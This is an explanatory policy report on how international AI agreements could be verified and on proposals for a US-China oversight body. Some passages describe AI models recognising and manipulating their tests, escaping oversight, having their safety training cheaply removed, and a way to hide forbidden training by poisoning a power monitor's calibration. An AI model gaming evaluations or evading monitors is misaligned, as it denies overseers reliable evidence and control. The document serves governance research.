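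*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a way to identify the type of work a chip is doing rather than the amount. Kimpson clamped a sensor to one chip's power supply, recorded the current during permitted work and set an alarm for anything that looked different. The system flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of ordinary use, typically within three seconds.

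The weak point is the first recording, a half-hour calibration. Adding about 90 seconds of training to it completely hid one disguised run without setting off any alarm on permitted work. The experiment also produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours. A single alarm is a poor basis for an estimate, but at that rate 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips, which this experiment did not try.

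### Records, tests and witnesses

A developer can prove how it trained a model by letting someone repeat part of the training. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientists' training runs, divides a run into short segments. The developer saves the state of the model at the start and end of each segment and publishes a digital fingerprint of these records, which would no longer match if anyone altered them. The segments to be checked are chosen at random only after the fingerprint is published. For each one, the checker restores the saved state, runs the same steps on the same data and compares the results.

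Inspectors who repeat a small random sample of segments will probably catch a developer who has faked even a modest share of them. If 5% of the segments are fake and an inspector repeats 60 at random, the chance of catching at least one fake is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a working prototype that streams such evidence to an outside website during training and compares the training data with known collections. Neither method can find a run that the developer never declared, so both depend on the chip and power checks.

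Tests of finished models can reveal dangers that training records would not show, but only in models that the developer hands over. If a tester fails to get a model to design a working cyberattack, that does not prove that the model can't do it, because the tester may have used the wrong prompt or the model may have recognised the test. Leading models recognise tests with up to 80% accuracy, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*.

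Staff might report violations that instruments miss. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) recommends rewards modelled on the US securities regulator's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and permanent auditors inside AI companies, like those the United States has kept at every nuclear power plant since 1978. These methods need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues could not say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A Chinese engineer who reported a state project to foreigners would risk prison, and an American who reported on a classified programme could face prosecution too.

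### How a fixed threshold wears out

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies the 3-fold and 60-fold rates to the example, with every run lasting 90 days on the same type of chip.

| | 3-fold fall each year | 60-fold fall each year |
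|---|---|---|
| Today | 32,000 chips, 32–48 MW | 32,000 chips, 32–48 MW |
| After one year | 10,700 chips, 11–16 MW | 540 chips, 0.5–0.8 MW |
| After two years | 3,600 chips, 4–5 MW | 9 chips, about 0.01 MW |

Satellites could no longer reliably detect such a run once it needed only around 10,000 chips, which would happen after 13 months at the slower rate and little more than three months at the faster one. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, and Al Ramiah and colleagues propose doing so whenever a new model matches the previous best with less computing power. But a lower threshold covers many more sites, which are also harder to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, would ban runs above 10^24 operations. A run of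 that size needs only about 320 chips for 90 days, and their cooling equipment would look much like a supermarket's.

Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, also weakens the threshold, because the smaller model inherits some of the larger one's abilities while its own training may stay far below the limit. A developer can also make a model more capable without more training by letting it work longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 operations of training in a simple system but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. None of the threshold laws the paper examined counts computing power used after training.

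Open-weight release leaves inspectors little to check. A model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, according to Barnett. Users can also undo a model's safety training cheaply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which this took ten examples and less than $0.20. The researchers used OpenAI's paid service, so closed models that customers can retrain have the same problem. Under an agreement that limited training but allowed publication, inspectors would have to catch a dangerous model before its release, because nobody could verify afterwards that every copy had been deleted.

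### Uranium can be weighed, but ability cannot

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment to determine how close it is to being usable in a bomb. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they could tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the similar but permitted SS-25 by measuring radiation from the warheads inside a closed canister. No instrument can measure what an AI model can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that methods for looking inside models do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

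Intended use is even harder to check, because the same model, with identical weights, can help one person design a vaccine and another design a pathogen. A kilogram of uranium that inspectors have sealed in a store also cannot be in a secret plant, but a model can be in both places because it can be copied.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that frontier development needs hugely expensive equipment and energy, even if the trained model is intangible. Inspectors could therefore use computing power as a stand-in for ability, since the newest abilities usually appear first in the largest training runs. Baker and colleagues accept that this cannot work indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor frontier development, so that governments could understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

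This reply is sound for a first warning, but on the figures above, a fixed threshold could lose much of its value well before the most ambitious checks are in wide use. Ansari cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that these checks, which are built into the chips themselves, need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in all. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*, however, finds that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, by adding special-purpose devices to data centres instead of waiting for new chips.

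Governments could gain time by restricting the research that makes training cheaper, but compliance would be even harder to check. Scher cites a finding that developers created about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing power. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Scher and Barnett both work at MIRI, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, so Scher is acknowledging a problem with his own side's proposal.

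### The problem of secrets

Developers often most want to protect the evidence that would prove their compliance. An inspector needs a model's weights, data and code to repeat part of its training run, and a rival who obtained them would have the model. Governments also worry about the inspectors' equipment. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking.

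Most remedies are designed to let inspectors learn whether a rule was broken and almost nothing else. Baker and colleagues describe a small computing centre that both sides have examined and can guard together. Agreed software would test the developer's files there and release only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail". Some chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which is meant to do something similar by keeping data encrypted for everyone except an approved program. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, especially by a state.

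The location of a data centre is less sensitive than its contents, although an enemy could use the location to choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that inspectors visit data centres to count chips and look for tampering, under terms like those of the START nuclear treaties. If there were no agreed way to check what the chips were doing, the MIRI draft treaty would require the owner to switch them off. Inspectors can confirm that chips are off without learning anything about a model, but the owner would lose all use of expensive equipment.

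Military computing is the hardest case, and Barnett warns that states may refuse to let anyone track the chips in sensitive military data centres. Exempting those sites would be the easy way to get states to sign, but a single exempt site with 32,000 chips could carry out the whole example training run.

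## Proposals for a body with both the United States and China

Some of the tools for checking AI development already work, but no organization exists to employ the inspectors who might use them. Researchers, executives and politicians have been proposing one since 2023. Most of the proposals borrow from nuclear inspection or financial regulation, and they disagree about how much power the body should have and whether China should help to found it.

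### OpenAI's agency in 2023 and 2026

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. They proposed an international authority over every project above a certain level of ability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Smaller projects would need no licence, and countries would still decide what an AI may say.

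Such an agency would set rules, check compliance and judge violations, and it could penalize companies by restricting deployment. Altman and his colleagues did not explain what would happen to a government that kept inspectors out, and they did not mention China. They expected companies to adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily and individual countries to follow. They also suggested capping the annual growth of AI capability.

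Less than a year later, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that interest in a single agency had faded, because AI raised too many different problems and relations between governments were too difficult. Altman still supports the idea. Slides from The Millennium Project (2026) quote him as saying that the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally.

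Chris Lehane's May 2026 proposal was more definite about China but vaguer about the body's powers. Lehane argued that AI "transcends" the usual trade disputes, giving governments a chance to build a global body. The United States would lead it, and it would link CAISI, the American testing centre, with other countries' safety institutes. Fox Business explained his comparison with the IAEA by noting that the agency includes China and sets safety standards for nuclear energy. Those standards are mostly advice, and the agency's inspections rest on separate agreements. A body that copied only the standards work would be a forum with good laboratories, able to assess and discuss evidence and to write frameworks and common tests.

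Lehane did not specify whether the linked institutes could demand a model that a developer refused to hand over, what would happen after a bad test result, or how members would vote. He also did not say which Chinese institution would take part, and China is not in the existing network. The United States, the intended leader, has withdrawn from the network's joint tests.

### What other leaders asked for

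On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

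Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The text he signed proposes something weaker. The institution would host discussions, set rules and perhaps help with verification, but the leaders did not ask for it to have the power to find violations or punish them. It could "enable" verification just by publishing test methods. The leaders also left the thresholds undefined, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* pointed out.

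The list of signatories is more promising than the wording, because it includes countries from both the American and Chinese camps. Kazakhstan and South Africa have signed the agreement for China's organisation in Shanghai, while Singapore and the United Arab Emirates belong to Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition. More than 30 leaders had endorsed the call by the end of October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). But none of the Security Council's five permanent members was among the first signatories.

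Other public figures made similar requests that month. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported one from a candidate to succeed Guterres. The Elders, a group of former national leaders, wrote that the United States and China must take the lead in starting negotiations on common safety standards. They added that cooperation was not meant to slow progress, so both governments would probably find their request easier to accept than a pause.

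RegulatingAI's *The Global Code* (2025) reported that the governance researcher Mark Robinson had called that year for a UN-led International AI Agency. Before creating the agency, he would seek an agreement between the United States and China, possibly by 2028, on the use of AI in nuclear command. The two presidents' 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons already covers part of this. Starting with a narrow promise makes sense between rivals, but keeping AI out of nuclear command would teach them little about how to inspect a laboratory in California or Hangzhou.

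### Speed limits, brakes and a ban

The heads of the leading American AI companies have asked far more of their own government than of any international body. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a regulator modelled on the FAA, the US aviation authority. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for the dangers of hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. The regulator could block a release and fine a company in proportion to its revenue. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers, according to Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI*.

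Amodei went further in two essays that autumn. The second, published on 30 November, set out five principles for legislation, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarised. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the model, and the government could stop its training. Amodei also wanted independent evaluators to work inside the companies, and a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

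These are plans for national law, with less detail on international action. In the first essay, Amodei proposed action inside companies, then among companies and governments, and finally worldwide, including with China. According to Trager (2026), Altman and Amodei have both called for treaties on AI safety and for measures to slow or "pace" progress. Their companies had already made any pause conditional on rivals pausing too.

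Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argued in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that neither country will slow down unless it is confident enough that the other is slowing down too. They are unlikely to agree on privacy, censorship or military use. But neither would benefit from AI that copies itself, escapes oversight or helps someone make a biological weapon, so she would limit a pact between them to dangers of that kind.

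Governments would agree in advance on warning signs and on what to do when one appears. Wagman's examples include:

- AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research on their own;
- increasingly skilful attempts by models to manipulate their tests;
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities;
- an unusual rise in a developer's use of computing power.

If the signs showed danger growing faster than safeguards, developers would slow or pause specified work before a model acquired the dangerous ability. Wagman thinks this is more realistic than a permanent speed limit. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice. In an earlier column for Fortune (2026), she had recommended FATF as a model because it combines expert review with real consequences.

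Her pact would set rules, check compliance and impose penalties, but someone would also have to judge whether a warning sign had appeared. Outsiders can estimate computing power from chips and electricity, but they can't see how much of a laboratory's research its own models are doing. Evaluators inside the company could, but Wagman notes that they solve the problem only within a laboratory, not between rivals. A Chinese official would have to believe an American evaluator's report, and vice versa. The snapback rule for Iran's sanctions suggests one way to prevent a deadlock. The brake would apply automatically after a complaint and stay on unless both governments agreed to release it. Either side could then misuse a complaint to delay the other, but it would have to stop its own developers too.

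MIRI's draft treaty is much stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Its limit of 10^24 operations is about a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used to train its 2023 model GPT-4. People could keep using existing AI applications, but no company could repeat the training that produced the better ones. The rules would be binding, and compliance would be checked more closely than under the other proposals, by tracking chips and verifying what they compute. The MIRI researchers concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign the treaty.

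### Trager's body for certifying countries

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, published the most practical current plan in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026. He sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI. He proposes a standards body that governments could set up within months, without a treaty or international inspectors in companies.

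The body would work in four steps:

1. Leaders or ministers announce it in a declaration, as the G7 did with FATF.
2. Members agree on safety standards and write them into their own laws.
3. The body certifies the countries that meet the standards and names those that do not.
4. Members trade AI technology only with countries that meet them.

The standards could ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure. They could require governments to make their companies accept outside monitoring and safety tests. Governments could also be required to ensure that AI develops its own successors only under strict supervision, and that people can stop the process. Members would revise the standards quickly after an incident, much as FATF adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

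The body would do much of its checking by reading laws and executive orders, which would show, without a visit, whether the United States requires companies to report incidents. It would also receive information from leading developers and from companies that rent out computing power. Computing providers would watch for forbidden activity on their servers and report it, much as banks report suspicious payments. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site that summarised the article, adds that providers would not fear losing customers to laxer rivals if every member country imposed the same duties. A worldwide register of computing power could follow.

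Members would apply the penalties themselves. They could refuse AI products whose supply chains include badly regulated countries, and withhold chips, cloud computing and the most capable models from those countries. Trager names the suppliers that could hurt a violator most: the Netherlands (chip-printing machines), Germany (precision optics), South Korea (memory), and Japan and Taiwan (chipmaking materials). Countries that complied would get better access to models, computing power and trade deals.

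In an earlier version of the plan, Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) suggested that a country might need to apply these trade limits to keep its own certificate. A government that kept selling chips to an uncertified country would then risk losing its suppliers too.

This body would perform five of the six functions and could rely on the UN's Scientific Panel or the International AI Safety Report for the sixth, assessing evidence. Of these proposals, only this one would give governments a penalty they could use without going through the Security Council or negotiating a treaty first.

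The body Trager proposes would have weaker checks than penalties. A law requiring incident reports does not prove that companies file honest ones, a problem FATF has also faced. Reports from computing providers would help with developers that rent servers from them, but Google trains its models in its own data centres and would be reporting on itself. A secret military project would have no outside provider. Trager accepts that the body could not match the checks of nuclear arms control or stop a secret state programme unless governments added chip tracking and inspections. He sees the body as preparation for a later treaty organisation.

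The decision rule is a bigger problem. Trager wants the United States and China to have permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, but no exemption from the standards. If withdrawing a certificate requires consensus, each country could block the withdrawal of its own. Both would then have the kind of veto they hold in the Security Council, which the body was supposed to avoid. Members could instead exclude a country from the decision on its own certificate or, as in aviation, let each government decide how to act on the findings. The United States and China might refuse to join under either rule.

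Taiwan would need a special arrangement. Export limits would have little effect unless they covered its chip factories, but Beijing opposes Taiwan's membership in organisations of sovereign states. The WTO admitted Taiwan as a separate customs territory, a formula that China accepted. Negotiating something similar could take longer than the few months Trager has in mind.

### The proposals compared

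| Proposal | Legal basis | Checking | Penalty | Decision rule | China's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Open | Inspections, audits and tests | Limits on deployment | Open | Not mentioned |
| Lehane, 2026 | Open | Tests by linked institutes | Open | Open, under US leadership | Member |
| Call for Control, 2026 | Open, through the UN | Would "enable verification" | None | Open | Could join as a UN member |
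| Wagman, 2026 | Pact between governments | Shared warning signs | Costs that make cheating a bad bet | Triggers agreed in advance | One of the two main parties |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Binding treaty | Chip tracking and checks on use | Owners must switch off chips that nobody can check | Coalition led by the two powers | Joint leader |
| Trager, 2026 | Summit declaration | Review of laws, reports from computing providers | Loss of trade in AI technology | Consensus in a core group | Permanent seat |

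The plans with the strongest checks need the most trust or the longest negotiations. The plans that governments could adopt quickly have no penalty, except Trager's, whose penalty would be hard to use against the two leading countries.

### Starting with allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how allies could begin without China. An International AI Agency would grow out of the safety institutes and the summits. It would first run tests, then monitor members' safeguards and later try out audits of data centres. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology. A second agreement would give each advanced chip an identity number and let only countries that met the agency's rules import the chips. The paper also proposes a joint American and allied project to build frontier AI, whose fifth and last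 phase would be agreements with adversaries.

The allies would have a strong bargaining position because many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. By comparison, each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The allies could also agree faster and share sensitive test methods more easily. China has joined established institutions before. It entered FATF 18 years after the G7 founded it and then accepted evaluations under rules it had not written.

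Some opponents of Chinese membership go further and think Beijing would join only to weaken the body. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements but uses its power to stop others from enforcing them. China's long delay in admitting foreign payment card companies supports this, but it did remove its rare earth quotas after losing at the WTO. The United States has also ignored rulings and later disabled the WTO's appeals body, so barring countries that have evaded enforcement would exclude both.

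### Including China from the start

The best argument for early membership is that China may otherwise join too late. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty 22 years after the treaty took effect, and FATF 18 years after that body was founded. China's best AI models are months behind American ones. If an allied body took even three years to bring China in, Chinese developers could release several generations of models outside its rules in the meantime, many with open weights.

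Early membership would also give China a reason to defend the rules. China accepted chemical weapons inspectors under a treaty it had helped negotiate. Rules that the United States and its allies had finished without China would look more like the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. The allies would also gain little leverage by threatening to withhold chips that China already cannot buy.

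Including China from the start has a drawback, because founders negotiate the terms. China could insist on narrower inspections, slower procedures or a larger role for the UN, and a body that waited for its signature might end up too weak to be worth joining. Wagman's narrow list of catastrophic risks would reduce this danger by leaving out most of what the two governments disagree about.

Plans to start with allies assumed the United States would lead, but the current US administration does not want to lead or join a global body. In 2026, starting without China would probably mean starting without the United States as well.

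Several proposals would not wait for the United States and China to join. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore, argues that a coalition of committed states, scientists and companies should begin, since waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis. It regards the United States and China as indispensable in the long run. In an essay summarised by PYMNTS, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr call for India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU to make access to their combined markets conditional on testing and independent audits. Trager also thinks his proposed body would be worth founding without the United States and China, because their companies would still want customers in Europe, India and the Gulf, and parts from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

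Market access gives governments leverage over both American and Chinese companies. But a government that shut out the best models would deprive its own hospitals and businesses of them, and the United States could retaliate with tariffs. Only two of the five suppliers Trager names, the Netherlands and Germany, were among the first signatories of the September call, and the coalition would need the other three to make its threats credible.

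Open-weight models would be harder to keep out, because a developer can put a file online without selling anything. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* suggests regulating the distributors. A neutral body would write standards on hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face could host a foreign open model only after it met those standards. This would reach most users of the largest Chinese models, because those models need expensive servers. It would not stop a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group from copying the file elsewhere.

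### Secrets and chips

How much China or the United States could learn by spying through a joint body depends on what the body does. Reviewing laws, as Trager suggests, would expose almost nothing that isn't already public. Shared tests are riskier, because a good test for hacking ability reveals which weaknesses the testers know about. Inspections inside a laboratory are the riskiest. Sceptics of a slowdown argue that countries would refuse monitoring equipment unless it protected their trade secrets, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*.

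The IAEA's nuclear rules offer a partial remedy because they let a state reject individual inspectors. Under a similar rule, the United States could keep Chinese nationals out of its AI laboratories, and China could keep out Americans. Both would then depend on inspectors from third countries who understood frontier AI well enough to notice cheating, but most people with that expertise work for American or Chinese companies. A joint body could begin with reviews of laws and shared incident reports and postpone laboratory visits until it had trained such inspectors, but this would delay the most important checks.

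Export controls could weaken China's incentive to join. Trager's trade rule would forbid members to supply countries that fail the standards, but it would not require anyone to supply countries that pass. China could therefore accept outside scrutiny, adopt every standard and receive its certificate, and still be unable to buy Nvidia's best chips.

The United States could relax its chip export controls in stages as China complied, but China would keep the chips delivered in the first year if it broke the agreement in the second. Renting China computing power in a third country would be safer for the United States, because the provider could switch it off. But China would then still depend on a service that its rival could end, and it has been trying to escape that dependence.

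### Who would lead, and from where

The American leadership Lehane proposes and the Shanghai headquarters of China's organisation are both poor starting points for a shared body. Each side would worry more about who appoints the staff, keeps the data and writes the first draft of a finding than about where the body is based.

Older institutions divided the seat and the leadership among countries. The IAEA has its seat in Vienna, the capital of a neutral country, and its first director general was an American congressman, Sterling Cole. FATF rotates its presidency among countries, and in July 2019 an American official handed it to a Chinese one during a trade war between their governments. An AI body could settle the question of rank with a neutral seat, a rotating presidency and equal numbers of senior staff from the two countries. It would still have to settle how the two vote on a finding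 against one of their own companies, and no division of posts can make up for a veto over such findings.

Both countries could gain from membership. The United States would learn more about Chinese developers, whose models it can now usually examine only after release. China would gain a say in standards that its exporters will have to meet anyway, and some protection against accidents in the American laboratories that build the strongest systems. Trager argues that membership would make it easier for both to sell AI abroad, since buyers would trust a certified supplier.

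Under strict rules on frontier training, the United States would give up more at first because its companies do more of this training, while China would risk being held in second place.

### Replies from Washington and Beijing

Neither government has accepted any of these plans. When Lehane made his proposal in May, Fox Business said it was unclear whether the Trump administration would support a Chinese role in setting global rules. Trump dismissed the wider demand for controls in mid-September, shortly after Amodei's first essay. He wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Lagardien (2026), in *China can reel in the runaway world and rogue behaviour of AI*, contrasts this with the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun's statement that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI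 governance. Guo made no commitment on China's behalf, but he criticised the rivalry rather than the idea of common rules.

Guterres welcomed the September call and repeated the request for an institution, but Trump rejected any such scheme the next day. Trager is more encouraged by the two presidents' later remarks about joint guardrails and human control. His article appeared only two days before 5 December, so officials have had little time to respond to it.

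The next attempt may come through the G20. Britain takes over its presidency from the United States in Miami in December 2026, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to conclude a "pact" on common AI standards at the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027. The G20 has created a body with China as a member before. At its London summit in 2009, it founded the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, by declaration.

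But the leaders had just lived through a banking crisis, and the American government wanted the new board. Burnham would need approval from both Beijing and Washington, which has asked the G20 not to govern AI. One official described the approach as almost a coalition of the willing, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico. Burnham will probably avoid a substantial announcement in Miami and begin with private talks. Few people know what form his pact would take.
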